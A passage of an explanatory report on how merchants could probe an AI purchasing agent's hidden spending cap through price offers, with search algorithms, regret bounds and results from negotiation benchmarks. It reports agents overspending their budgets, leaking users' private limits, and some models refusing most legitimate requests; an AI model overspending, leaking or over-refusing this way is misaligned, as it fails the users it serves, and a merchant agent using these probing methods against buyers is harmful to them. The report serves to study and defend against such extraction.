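The four-cap example depends on the merchant knowing that users favour certain amounts. The sample instructions for purchasing agents use round limits, $1,000 for the concert tickets and $3,000 for the vacation, but developers and journalists wrote them. There seems to be no published data on the caps that real users set, so the evidence that they favour certain amounts comes from other decisions about money.

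The nearest equivalent to a cap may be a limit order, in which an investor sets in advance the worst price they will accept. *Does cognitive limitation affect investor behavior and performance* covers more than 100 million limit order quotes on the Taiwan futures exchange between 2003 and 2008. Among individual investors, 4.1% of prices ended in "00", compared with the roughly 1% expected if investors had no preference for round numbers.

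In *Monthly Payment Targeting and the Demand for Maturity*, Argyle, Nadauld and Palmer studied 500,000 used-car loans and found that monthly payments also bunch at round numbers. According to MIT News, the number of payments drops by 16% just above multiples of $100. A monthly payment is closer to a purchase budget than a futures trade is, but borrowers settle on the payment while looking at actual loan terms, whereas a user may set a cap before seeing any price.

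For *Round Bidding in Auctions*, van Oldeniel, Snyder and Soetevent (2025) collected 5.3 million bids from a Dutch website that sells items such as event tickets, headphones and beauty treatments. Bids had to be in whole euros. Multiples of five make up 20% of whole numbers but accounted for 31% of the bids, with especially high peaks at multiples of 50. People bid fewer round numbers as they gained experience. A bid isn't a budget, though. Round winning bids were a euro or more higher than other winning bids for the same item, and the economists attribute this to a bias rather than careful budgeting.

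A preference of that strength would barely help the merchant. Suppose the 26 multiples of five between $100 and $227 share a 31% chance equally, and the remaining 102 amounts share the other 69% equally. The entropy falls from 7 bits to about 6.95, so even a perfect search would save only about a twentieth of an offer on average. The merchant would save a whole offer only if users rounded their caps much more heavily than these bidders rounded their bids.

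They may well do so, because a cap is a rough safety limit that a user sets once, while a bidder can win by going a euro higher. If all caps were multiples of $25, the merchant would have six candidates and need at most three offers. Credit card repayments suggest how it might guess the right one. When the minimum payment rises just enough to rule out £50, payments at the next round number jump by 15% to 20%, according to *Round Number Preferences and Left-Digit Bias*. A user who finds $150 too low for a $140 grinder plus possible extras might likewise choose $200.

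A cap that isn't a round number gives the user some protection against a merchant that tests only round numbers. With the $183 cap, the agent accepts $175 and refuses $200, so the merchant settles on $175, which is $8 below the cap. The user gains more by setting a cap just below a round number. Lowering the cap from $200 to $199 reduces this merchant's price from $200 to $175. The protection ends if the merchant keeps searching, since five more offers can find any cap from $175 to $199.

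### Doubling search when there is no upper limit

Binary search needs a highest possible cap to start from, and the merchant may set it too low. If the user's cap were $300 and the merchant searched only up to $227, the agent would accept all seven offers and the merchant would conclude that the cap was $227. For a custom-made product or an unusual trip, the merchant might have no sensible upper limit to use.

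*An Almost Optimal Algorithm for Unbounded Searching* (Bentley and Yao, 1975) solves this problem with a two-stage search. Applied here, the merchant first quotes $1, $3, $7, $15 and so on, each one less than a power of two, until the agent refuses. The merchant then runs a binary search between the last two quotes. If n is the lowest whole-dollar price the agent refuses, which is one dollar above its cap, the full search takes 2⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 offers, where the brackets mean rounding down. With a cap of $183, n is 184 and the search takes 15 offers, about twice as many as a binary search with a known upper limit.

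A merchant that has an ordinary price can save some of these offers by starting from that price. If it knows that the agent would pay $140, it quotes prices that are $1, $3, $7, $15, $31 and $63 higher. The agent accepts $141, $143, $147, $155 and $171, then refuses $203. That leaves 32 possible caps, from $171 to $202, and binary search finds the right one in five more offers, or 11 in total. The formula also gives 11, with n now equal to 44, the lowest increase that the agent refuses.

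If the cap is close to the ordinary price, doubling is faster than binary search over the whole range. Finding a cap of $145 this way takes five offers. A merchant that uses doubling therefore finds tight caps sooner, although users who set them can also lose less.

Bentley and Yao found faster versions by applying the same idea to the first stage, which makes the steps grow much more quickly. For a cap of $10,000, measured in cents from zero, the basic method takes 39 offers and the next version takes 28. But the faster search includes a quote of more than $21 million, which any agent that checks whether a price is plausible would notice. Bentley and Yao also proved that every search without an upper limit must, for some arbitrarily high caps, take roughly log₂ n + log₂ log₂ n + log₂ log₂ log₂ n + … offers. Beigel later showed that this lower bound is essentially the best possible.

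### When to stop searching

A merchant usually doesn't need to find the exact cap. In the seven-offer search, the agent accepts $180 at the third offer. At that price the merchant can already collect $40 of the $43 between the ordinary price and the cap, and the last four offers add only $3.

Each offer may cost the merchant something, such as reserved stock, computing time or the chance that the agent goes elsewhere. The merchant should then make another offer only if the expected gain in price exceeds that cost. If L is the highest price the merchant knows the agent will pay, the expected gain from quoting p is p − L multiplied by the probability that the agent accepts. When N possible caps remain and all are equally likely, this gain peaks at N/4 dollars, with p in the middle of the range. Binary search therefore also picks the price with the highest expected immediate gain.

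Suppose the merchant would sell at any price in its range. Before the first offer, it can count on only $100. The first offer raises that amount by $32 on average, and the next six raise it by $16, $8, $4, $2, $1 and 50 cents. If each offer costs the merchant $3, it should stop after four. For the $183 cap, it would know by then that the cap is between $180 and $187, and would charge $180. Searching to the cent makes even less sense, because the seven extra offers would add about 50 cents altogether.

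Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, developed a similar rule for choosing prenatal tests. Their program starts with a probability distribution over a patient's preferences and presents threshold questions about the risks the patient would accept. It picks each question for the largest expected improvement in the decision, and stops when the expected loss from deciding on the information gathered so far falls below a set level. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* states the principle behind this: information can be ignored if the burden of obtaining it outweighs its value.

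Chajewska and colleagues also proved, under certain assumptions, that the most valuable question is always about a point where two courses of action are equally good. For a shop that sells the grinder only at $140, $160 or $180, this means testing $160 or $180, never a price in between such as $170. If the agent will pay $140, the shop needs at most two offers to choose its price.

Their rule evaluates only the next question, because considering every future combination of questions and answers is intractable. This does no harm in the grinder example, where each offer is worth half as much as the one before, but it can make a merchant stop too early when a few users have very high caps. Suppose an offer costs $10, and the cap is $100 with probability 70%, $130 with probability 27% and $400 with probability 3%. Quoting either $130 or $400 brings an expected gain of $9, which is less than the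 offer costs. But if the agent accepts $130, the chance that its cap is $400 rises to 10%, and the expected gain from then quoting $400 is $27. A merchant that quotes $130 first, and $400 only after an acceptance, gains an average of $4.10 after paying for the offers.

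## Probing when a purchase ends the deal or a refusal costs a sale

Binary search finds the grinder buyer's cap in seven offers only if the merchant can keep making offers after one is accepted. If the first acceptance completes the sale, a merchant that opens at $164 sells the grinder for $19 less than the buyer's $183 cap.

When acceptances are binding, only a refusal leads to another offer, so the merchant has to approach the cap from above, starting with a high price and lowering it until the agent accepts.

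### Lowering the price step by step

Suppose the merchant considers every cap between $100 and $228 equally likely. This is the earlier range of 128 whole-dollar caps, treated as continuous to simplify the algebra. The grinder costs the merchant nothing to supply. The agent satisfices, so it takes the first price within its cap. If it refuses a price, it stays for the merchant's remaining offers.

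If the merchant can make only one offer, at price p, the agent accepts with probability (228 − p)/128. The average revenue is p(228 − p)/128, which peaks at about $101.50 when p = $114. That is only slightly more than the merchant would get by charging $100, which every agent in the range accepts. The best single price is below the ordinary price of $140 only because the example ignores costs. If each grinder cost the merchant $60, the best price would be $144.

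With n offers, at falling prices p₁, p₂, … pₙ, an agent pays p₂ if its cap is between p₂ and p₁, and so on down the list. The average revenue R therefore satisfies:

128 × R = p₁(228 − p₁) + p₂(p₁ − p₂) + … + pₙ(pₙ₋₁ − pₙ)

Each price except the last appears in two neighbouring terms. Setting the derivative to zero puts it halfway between the prices before and after it, counting $228 as the price before p₁. The best prices are therefore equally spaced. The same calculation would set the last price at half the one before, which would be $76 with two offers. But no agent in the range refuses $100, so the merchant has no reason to go lower. For n of at least 2, the merchant therefore goes from $228 down to $100 in n steps of 128/n dollars.

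An agent's cap is equally likely to fall within any of these steps, and the agent pays the price at the bottom of its step. That price is on average half a step, or 64/n dollars, below the agent's cap. The average cap is $164, so the merchant earns an average of 164 − 64/n dollars per agent.

| Offers allowed | Prices | Average revenue | Price paid with a $183 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $114 | $101.53 | $114 |
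| 2 | $164, $100 | $132 | $164 |
| 4 | $196, $164, $132, $100 | $148 | $164 |
| 8 | $212, $196, $180, … $100 | $156 | $180 |
| 16 | $220, $212, $204, … $100 | $160 | $180 |

The second offer is worth about $30 to the merchant, while going from eight offers to 16 adds only $4. Finding the cap to the nearest dollar can also take 128 offers, compared with seven in binary search, because the merchant has to come down in steps of $1.

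A merchant that kept halving the range would offer $164, $132, $116, $108, $104, $102 and $101, and would earn about $142 on average, compared with about $155 if it used seven equal steps. It would earn less because it would use most of its offers on agents with low caps, from whom it has little to gain.

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) describes a rule for repeated sales of advertising space in which the seller also starts at the highest price and lowers it after each refusal. Unlike a satisficing agent, the buyers in that paper may refuse prices they can afford in order to get lower ones later.

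### When the agent may leave

The agent may buy elsewhere after a refusal, or simply give up. Let s be the probability that it stays for the next offer. With two offers, the second at $100, the average revenue now satisfies:

128 × R = p₁(228 − p₁) + 100s(p₁ − 100)

This is highest at p₁ = 114 + 50s. If the agent always stays, the merchant opens at $164, as before. If the agent leaves half the time, the merchant opens at $139 and earns about $112. In that case, a third offer would add nothing, because the risk of losing the sale outweighs the higher price.

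Even a small chance that the agent will leave after a refusal greatly reduces what a merchant can gain from making many offers. Suppose the agent leaves after 10% of refusals. The best prices are then about $178, $142, $118, $104 and $100, and a sixth offer doesn't help. The largest price cuts come first, when the merchant has the most to lose from another refusal. The merchant earns about $134 on average, only slightly more than it would earn from two offers to an agent that always stays.

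This protects buyers on average, but some pay more. The agent with the $183 cap accepts the opening offer of $178 for the grinder. It would have paid $164 to a merchant who was limited to four offers and certain that the agent would stay.

### What a refusal costs in repeat purchases

An acceptance ends the deal only if the agent doesn't come back. AP2 lets a user approve repeat purchases under one mandate, with a frequency such as monthly and, optionally, a maximum number of payments. Suppose a café's agent orders a case of coffee beans every month and may pay up to $183 each time. The merchant has the same range of possible caps as before, but it can now raise its price after an acceptance because there will be another order next month.

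When a refusal costs the merchant a sale, quoting just above the cap loses far more than quoting just below it. Suppose the cap is $183. If the merchant quotes $180, it loses $3, but if it quotes $184, the agent refuses and it loses the whole $183. *Learning to Price Against a Moving Target* (2021) identifies this asymmetry as one of the two main features of such pricing problems, along with the yes-or-no replies. The merchant's regret is its total loss over all purchases, compared with a merchant that knew the cap from the start.

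In the seven-offer binary search, the agent refuses $196, $188 and $184. If each refusal loses that month's order, the merchant's regret is $572, more than the revenue from three sales at the cap. The merchant then knows the cap is $183 and can charge that price for as long as the mandate lasts.

If the agent will consider a second quote in the same month after refusing the first, most of this loss disappears, because the merchant can go back to the highest price the agent has already accepted and still make a sale. The same search then costs the merchant $48 instead of $572. The methods below assume instead that each refusal loses one order.

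### Cautious search

*The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* (2003), by Robert Kleinberg and Frank Thomson Leighton, presents a cheaper way to search. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award*, the paper began research on learning from posted prices. In it, a seller with an unlimited supply of an item, such as a song, offers it to a series of buyers who each want one copy. If all the buyers have the same limit, this is the same problem as selling repeatedly to one agent with a fixed cap.

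Later papers call the method cautious search. The step size, ε, is a fraction of the merchant's original range, and T is the number of purchases the merchant expects.

1. Start from the lowest possible cap, with ε = 1/2.
2. At each purchase, raise the price by one step, for as long as the agent accepts.
3. After a refusal, fall back to the last accepted price. The cap is less than one step above it.
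4. Replace ε by ε² and climb again from that price in smaller steps.
5. When the remaining range is narrower than 1/T of the original, stop searching and charge the last accepted price.

If the next step would take the price to the top of the remaining range, the merchant skips it and moves to the smaller steps. In the coffee example, the steps are $64, $32, $8 and 50 cents, but the merchant can round the last one up to $1 because the caps are whole dollars.

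| Step | Offers | Cap is now between |
|---|---|---|
| $64 | $164 accepted | $164 and $227 |
| $32 | $196 refused | $164 and $195 |
| $8 | $172 and $180 accepted, $188 refused | $180 and $187 |
| $1 | $181, $182 and $183 accepted, $184 refused | $183 |

This doesn't improve the result for the $183 cap. The agent refuses three offers, the same number as in the binary search, and the merchant's regret is slightly higher, at $585.

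The advantage of cautious search appears when the cap is $164. Both methods happen to offer exactly $164 first. The agent then refuses all six of binary search's remaining offers, which costs the merchant $984. It refuses only three of cautious search's offers ($196, $172 and $165), so the regret is half as much. Averaged over all 128 caps, the regret is $570.50 for binary search and $445.50 for cautious search.

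A merchant that never searched and always charged $100 would lose an average of $63.50 per order. By the eighth order, these losses would exceed the total cost of the cautious search. If a user buys monthly and keeps the same cap for a year, the merchant has enough time to profit from finding it.

### Why the regret grows so slowly

The difference between the two methods grows with the number of purchases. A general comparison sets the lowest possible cap at 0 and the highest at 1, so that a lost sale costs at most 1.

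When a cautious search reaches a step of 1/16, the previous step was 1/4, so the remaining range is at most 1/4 wide. The agent can accept at most four of these steps before the merchant reaches the top of the range. Each accepted price is at most 1/4 too low, so the acceptances together cost at most 1. The agent can refuse only once before the merchant moves to a smaller step, and that refusal costs at most another 1. In general, for a step of size ε, the remaining range is at most √ε wide, and there are at most 1/√ε acceptances, each costing at most √ε. *Dynamic Pricing in Two-Sided Markets* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this accounting for a similar search, with a total of at most two units for each step size.

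Squaring shrinks the steps quickly, from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536. The exponent of 2 doubles each time, so the merchant reaches a step of 1/T after about log₂ log₂ T squarings. From then on, each purchase costs the merchant at most 1/T, so even T purchases cost at most 1. The regret therefore grows like log log T.

Binary search has no such limit on refusals. *Learning in repeated auctions* shows this with a cap of 1/2. With 65,536 purchases, the merchant makes 16 offers to locate the cap to within 1/65,536. The agent accepts the first and refuses the other 15, for a regret of 7.5. Cautious search gets four refusals in the same case, for a regret of 2.

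The table gives the most that each method can lose by this accounting, in multiples of the highest possible price.

| Purchases | Binary search: refusals | Binary search: regret | Cautious search: refusals | Cautious search: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 256 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| 65,536 | 16 | 17 | 5 | 11 |
| 4.3 billion | 32 | 33 | 6 | 13 |

Each row squares the number of purchases in the row above, which doubles the possible refusals in a binary search but adds only one in a cautious search.

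*Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* gives a regret bound of 3 ln ln T + 8 for cautious search over T purchases, with at most log log T refusals. (The table allows one more refusal because it also counts the first step size.) The bound is about 15.9 for a million purchases and 10.7 for 12 monthly orders. The second figure is a weak guarantee, since losing all 12 sales would give a regret of at most 12. The bound is more useful for agents that make thousands of small purchases, such as those that pay for each data query.

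No other method can improve on the log log T rate, as Feng and Rezaeimoghadam (2026) note in their review of earlier work in *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments*. The reason is a trade-off the merchant faces at every stage against an opponent who chooses each reply to hurt it as much as possible, provided that some cap still fits all the replies. When the remaining range has width w, the opponent refuses any price increase of more than about w², and the merchant loses a sale. The opponent accepts smaller increases, but the merchant needs about 1/w of them to narrow the range much and loses about w on each, which also adds up to about one sale. Either way, the merchant loses a roughly constant amount in narrowing the range from w to w², and it needs about log log T of these reductions.

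Cautious search usually takes longer to find the cap. In the coffee example it can take up to 12 offers, while binary search always takes seven. The difference grows with the precision the merchant wants, because binary search halves the range with every offer, while cautious search guarantees only that the range after m offers is at most 2/m of the original, according to *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations*. A merchant that mainly wants the information, perhaps to use on a larger sale later, would still choose binary search and accept the lost orders.

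### When a reply is wrong

Cautious search relies on every refusal being correct. Suppose the café's agent misreads the $172 offer and refuses it, although its cap is $183. The merchant concludes that the cap is below $172, climbs in $1 steps to $171, and stays there. It charges $12 less than the agent would accept on every later order, and never discovers the error because it has no reason to try $172 again.

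*Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that recovers from such errors. It works like binary search, but before testing the middle of a range, the merchant offers the prices at both ends. The agent should accept the lower one and refuse the upper one. If either reply is unexpected, the merchant goes back to the previous, wider range. In the café's case, the merchant would offer $172 again, the agent would accept, and the merchant would discard the range below $172.

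These checks are expensive because the merchant quotes prices it expects the agent to refuse. If C replies are wrong and the merchant knows C, the regret grows like C + log T. If it doesn't know C, Kalupahana and colleagues prove a weaker rate of C + log² T. They also cite an earlier proof that no method can achieve C + log log T, so a merchant that allows for errors loses the main advantage of cautious search.

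In Kalupahana and colleagues' general model, a buyer can wrongly accept an offer or wrongly refuse one. An agent whose software enforces the cap may refuse an affordable offer, but it can't complete a purchase above the cap. The researchers call such buyers cautious, and report that earlier work had already reached a rate of C + log T for them when C is known.

### Searching for a total budget

The café's owner might also set a total budget of $600 for all the orders, besides the $183 cap on each one.

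If the merchant repeats the seven-offer binary search under this budget, the agent accepts $164, $180 and $182, spending $526. The last offer, $183, is within the cap, but the agent refuses it because only $74 of the budget remains. The merchant wrongly concludes that the cap is $182.

An agent that has spent S accepts a price p only if p is at most the cap and S + p is at most the total budget. A refusal shows that at least one of these conditions fails, but not which. The merchant can find out by repeating a price that the agent has already accepted, such as $182. If the agent now refuses it on the same terms, a fixed cap can't be the reason, and the budget is the likely explanation.

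Timing also helps to distinguish the cap from the budget. Early in a budget, the agent usually has enough money left for any single order, so a refused order probably exceeded the cap. The merchant can learn the cap from these early orders and use later refusals to estimate the budget.

To find the budget, the merchant should search for the original total, B, because it stays the same while the remaining amount shrinks. Each offer is then a threshold query about whether B is at least S + p. After the agent has spent $526 and refused $182, B must be between $526 and $707. The merchant needs smaller orders to narrow this down, such as half a case or a single bag:

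- It offers half a case for $91. The agent refuses, so B is at most $616.
- It offers a smaller bag for $45. The agent accepts and has now spent $571, so B is between $571 and $616.
- It offers another bag for $23. The agent accepts and has now spent $594, so B is between $594 and $616.

Each offer still roughly halves the range, but the lower end is always the amount the agent has already spent. A merchant that knew nothing about B beforehand therefore can't be certain that the agent can afford even one more dollar, and it can identify the exact budget only when the agent has nothing left. That figure is useful to the merchant only if the owner sets the same budget again.

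The budget also changes the price the merchant should charge. Suppose the café needs four cases. At $183 each, the agent can afford only three, and the merchant receives $549. At $150 each, it buys all four for $600. A merchant that has found only the cap would charge the higher price and earn $51 less.

*Learning to Price against a Budget and ROI Constrained Buyer* (Golrezaei, Jaillet and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for advertising space. The buyer has a total budget and requires a minimum return on its spending. As the price rises, the seller's revenue first increases, then stays flat and finally falls. For example, an agent with a $600 budget that wants up to ten small orders buys all ten at $40 each and spends $400. It spends the full $600 whether it buys ten at $60, eight at $75 or six at $100. At a high enough price, the purchases no longer give the buyer its required return,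 and it spends less.

The seller in their model keeps one price for a whole episode of many offers, records the revenue, and uses a binary search over prices to find the most profitable one, without trying to interpret individual refusals. This takes far more purchases than a search for a cap, but it also works when the buyer is still learning how best to spend its money. The height of the flat part of the revenue curve equals the buyer's budget per period, so a seller that finds the flat part has effectively learned the budget.

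### Spending at other shops

The merchant can keep track of S only if it knows about all the agent's purchases. If the agent also spends from the same budget elsewhere, old acceptances become unreliable, since an agent that could afford $150 last week may have only $90 left today. Old refusals remain informative because spending elsewhere can only lower the remaining amount. If $150 was more than the agent had left last week, it still is, unless the owner has added money or the agent has received a refund.

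Feng and Rezaeimoghadam analyse a limit that can rise or fall between purchases without the seller's knowledge. Even a tiny fall can make the buyer refuse a price it accepted before, and the seller then loses the whole sale. For a single product, their method finds the limit by binary search, then sets a price slightly below the highest one expected to be accepted. It restarts the search whenever the buyer refuses that price, and at regular intervals in case the limit has risen.

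No deterministic method can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than √(TV) + log log T, where V is the sum of the changes on the same scale from 0 to 1. With T = 100 purchases and V = 0.25, √(TV) is 5, while log₂ log₂ T is less than 3. Spending that the merchant doesn't see can therefore cost it more than the original search. Letting the agent buy from several shops under one budget gives the user some protection, as long as the shops don't share what they learn.

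### Cancelled and refunded tests

A merchant might try to learn the budget without keeping the sale, by cancelling or refunding each test order. Whether this works depends on how the payment system counts such orders. Under AP2's budget rule, the verifier adds each approved amount to a running total. AP2's definition of the budget doesn't include a rule for subtracting an amount later. Read literally, it has these effects:

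- If the agent leaves before it signs a payment mandate, the total doesn't change.
- If the verifier approves the payment but the merchant never charges it, the amount still counts, although no money has moved.
- If the merchant charges the agent and then refunds it, the amount still counts, although the user has the money back.

Suppose the agent has made three orders at $150 and the merchant has refunded one. Under the literal rule, the agent has used $450 of its $600 budget, so it refuses a $160 offer. If the credential provider restores refunded amounts, the agent has used only $300, so it accepts. A merchant that assumes the wrong rule will misjudge the remaining budget by $150.

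Under the literal rule, a refunded test uses up part of the budget just as a real sale does, so the merchant learns no more from it than from a sale. But the rule also harms the user. A merchant that cancels four approved orders of $150 uses up the $600 budget without delivering anything, and the agent can't buy from anyone else under that mandate.

Restoring refunded amounts to the budget fixes this but makes the search much easier. The merchant could accept four orders at $150, refund them all, and know that at least $600 is available, which it can't learn from binding sales. A credential provider could restore refunded amounts only after a delay, or only when the user confirms the refund. Either would return the budget to the user while preventing the merchant from running one test after another.

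Cancelled tests can also delay later orders. AP2 enforces a monthly frequency by requiring enough time to pass since the mandate's previous "presentation", not since the last completed purchase. If the verifier counts a cancelled test as a presentation, the café's real order could fail until the following month. The merchant might then mistake the failure for evidence about the cap or the budget.

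## Tests of AI buyers and sellers with hidden budgets

The price searches described so far assume that the agent's replies depend only on its limit. But AI agents often negotiate in ordinary language, and an agent may state its limit or buy before a search has begun. No published study appears to have measured how accurately a merchant can find a purchasing agent's cap by systematically varying the price. The closest experiments test either buying agents with a budget to protect or selling agents that try to infer the buyer's budget.

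### How a larger budget changes the price

Zhu and colleagues varied the budget directly. They collected 100 real products, including electronics, cars and houses, and gave both agents the retail price. Only the seller agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Each buyer agent received one of five budgets, shown here for a grinder that retails at $140 and costs the shop $100:

- 20% above retail ($168)
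- the retail price ($140)
- halfway between retail and wholesale ($120)
- the wholesale cost ($100)
- 20% below wholesale ($80)

The nine models came from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba and ranged from GPT-3.5 to o3. Each played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for 50 of the products.

Agents with larger budgets got smaller discounts. The average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between budget levels, or about $12 on the grinder. Part of this gap arises because an agent with $120 can't buy a $140 grinder without a discount. But agents with budgets at or above the retail price also tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it was within budget, although they were told to get the lowest price possible. A user who sets a generous cap as a safety limit may therefore pay more even if the merchant never tries to find the cap.

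Some agents also exceeded their budgets. GPT-4o-mini did so in 0.4% of negotiations and DeepSeek-V3 in 0.5%. The rates for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini were between 1.7% and 3%. Qwen2.5-14B overspent in 4.8% of negotiations, GPT-3.5 in 6.3% and Qwen2.5-7B in 11.8%. All the overspending happened with budgets below the retail price. Even if software blocks such a purchase at payment, a merchant that assumed the agreed price was within the agent's budget would overestimate the cap.

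Using a better model as the buyer had surprisingly little effect on the average discount. Changing the buyer's model moved it by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

### Agents that state their budget

With the largest budget, some buyers in the same experiment paid more than the retail price. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked for the budget early on, the buyer named it, and the seller quoted a price close to it. The buyer then accepted without objecting. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and the Qwen2.5 models sometimes overpaid in this way, but the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never did.

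An agent that answers a direct question about its budget gives the merchant in one message what a binary search needs seven offers to find. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, and the agents' instructions to keep the budget secret were weak. The core prompt told them not to reveal it "unless necessary", so an agent could decide that a direct question made it necessary. The full prompt in the appendix omits that line and tells the agent to reply to any offer above the budget by saying it can't afford it.

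*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests whether an agent protects its user's private facts when another party tries to extract them through questions, flattery and false urgency. In one case from its benchmark, PrincipalBench, the user is asking $15,000 for a car but would accept $12,000, a minimum that is the seller's equivalent of a spending cap. The agent fails if it reveals the $12,000 or the seller's keenness, or if it gives in to an ultimatum. It also fails if it refuses its user's reasonable requests, so it can't do well by refusing everything.

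Nine of the 13 models mostly told the two kinds of request apart. Across the 36 core scenarios, these nine leaked a private fact in 12% of conversations and a private limit, such as a lowest price, in 2%. On 24 scenarios that Li and Shi wrote later, the rates rose to 18% and 9%. These averages include scenarios with no price limit at stake, so an agent that has a limit to protect probably reveals it more often than the averages indicate. They also combine conversations with and without instructions to protect the user's interests.

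Three other models, including GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B, never revealed a private limit and rarely leaked anything else. They did this by refusing so often that they also turned down legitimate requests in 67% of the core conversations and 82% of the later ones. Li and Shi tried to get models to protect private information and still answer legitimate requests, first with a prompt of seven rules and then by training smaller models, but each method reduced leaks only by increasing refusals. That trade-off may matter less in shopping, because a purchasing agent has little legitimate reason to discuss its budget with a merchant, and a checkout that accepts only structured requests gives it no opportunity to do so.

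Clearer instructions reduced leakage only modestly in *MAGPIE* (2025), a benchmark of privacy in negotiations between several agents. Compared with implicit instructions, telling agents exactly which items to withhold and the penalty for disclosing them cut leakage by 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the implicit instructions, GPT-4 fully disclosed 11.0% of private items and partly disclosed 48.8%. The items covered much more than budgets, but partly disclosing a cap can be almost as damaging as fully disclosing it. An agent that answers a $190 offer with "that's slightly over our limit" reveals that its cap is just under $190.

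### What the conversation reveals without a number

An agent that never states its budget can still give clues to it through how it shops. To measure this, Alavi and Nozari had a buyer agent discuss wireless headphones with a seller agent for up to four turns. A third model then read the transcript, without access to the product catalogue, and estimated the most the buyer would pay. The buyers' actual budgets ranged from $50 to $500.

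In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer agent received a dollar budget and a strict instruction to keep it confidential. In the other half, it received no budget, only a description of the consumer, such as a consultant who travels often and wants reliable headphones for long flights and client calls.

| | Confidential budget | Description of the consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the estimate when the true amount rises by $100 | $21 | $100 |
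| Average error of the estimate | $92 | $48 |

The descriptions revealed far more than the confidential numbers did. Removing every mention of occupation, lifestyle, possessions and money from the transcripts barely reduced the leak, and the estimate still rose by $93 for each $100. The information came from how the agent shopped, such as which features it asked about and whether it hesitated over a $40 difference.

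These results may overstate what a merchant could learn about real people. The researchers chose the amount each description was meant to suggest, and the model that estimated it probably shares the buyer model's assumptions about what consultants and students spend, while actual consultants differ in their spending. Two more descriptions at each price level gave the same overall result, so it is unlikely to be an accident of wording, but they don't show whether the estimates would hold for real people.

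A merchant that can also vary its price could shorten its search by first estimating the agent's limit from a conversation. A binary search over the 451 whole-dollar limits from $50 to $500 takes up to nine offers. If the merchant's estimate were always within $48 of the true limit, 97 possibilities would remain and the search would take up to seven.

The weak result for confidential budgets does little to show that they are safe from probing. Alavi and Nozari suggest that the agent treats the budget as a filter on what it may say, so the rest of the conversation hardly depends on it. But the agent's replies to prices must still depend on the budget.

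### Taking the first acceptable offer

AI buyers seem to settle for a good-enough offer even when they aren't told to. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents look for restaurants and building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay for one of the proposals they receive. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive. Responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did.

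This bias concerns the choice between businesses, so it doesn't show that agents will accept a high price from the only shop they visit. The early settlements that Zhu and colleagues observed are better evidence on that point. Together, the two findings suggest that telling an agent to seek the best deal doesn't reliably stop it from settling for one that is merely good enough.

An agent that buys at the first acceptable price is easy to overcharge, but the merchant can't keep testing for its cap after the sale. Starting high and coming down is especially risky in a market like Microsoft's simulation, where speed matters so much, because a merchant whose first offer exceeds the cap could easily lose the sale to a competitor.

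### Language models against a simple pricing rule

In the benchmark *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026), a seller agent has up to five rounds to sell a fixed set of options for a Mercedes saloon. The seller sees the list price, its own cost, and the buyer's age band, income band, household type and intended use of the car, but not the most the simulated buyer will pay. The buyer accepts any price up to that limit and otherwise refuses, makes a counter-offer or leaves.

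Three language models each played the seller in 7,500 negotiations. Lei compared them with a seller that chose randomly and with one that followed a simple concession rule, opening at about 2.2 times the list price and coming down in equal steps to 1.1 times. The rule is a version of the falling-price search that suits negotiations where acceptances are binding.

| Seller | Sales completed | Average profit per negotiation | Average rounds |
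|---|---|---|---|
| Concession rule | 72.7% | $14,774 | 1.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.0% | $6,749 | 1.03 |
| Random | 57.7% | $6,572 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | $4,514 | 1.00 |

The language models sold to almost every buyer in the first round, so they hardly searched for the buyers' budgets. They made less than half the profit of the concession rule. A prompt that described the scenario in more detail reduced DeepSeek V4 Flash's profit to $4,143. The three models ran with their reasoning mode off. In a smaller test of 100 negotiations with reasoning on, DeepSeek V4 Pro also settled in the first round and averaged $5,232.

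The models look less foolish when these profits are converted into prices. If every option is equally likely, the average set has a list price of about $13,700 and costs the seller half of that. DeepSeek V4 Flash's profit of $6,816 per sale then implies that it charged almost exactly the list price, while the concession rule's $20,328 implies about twice the list price. The simulated buyers evidently accept prices that high often, but a real purchasing agent could look up the list price and go elsewhere. The benchmark therefore shows that these models didn't search for a hidden limit when doing so would have raised their profits, but it is weaker evidence that they couldn't have found one.

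### Inferring the other side's limit

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes *TERMS-Bench*, a test in which an agent exchanges offers and messages with a simulated counterpart for up to ten rounds. The agent plays the buyer in half of the negotiations and the seller in the other half. The counterpart has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a stance, which can be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. In every round, the agent reports its estimate of all three.

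Each of 13 language models played 1,800 negotiations. When a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the gap between the two sides' limits, the highest share of any model. GPT-5.5 captured 61% and GPT-4o-mini 19%. A fixed rule that moved 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer captured 39%. Unlike in PrefBench, the stronger models clearly beat the simple rules, but they ran at their highest reasoning effort and the rules were less aggressive than PrefBench's.

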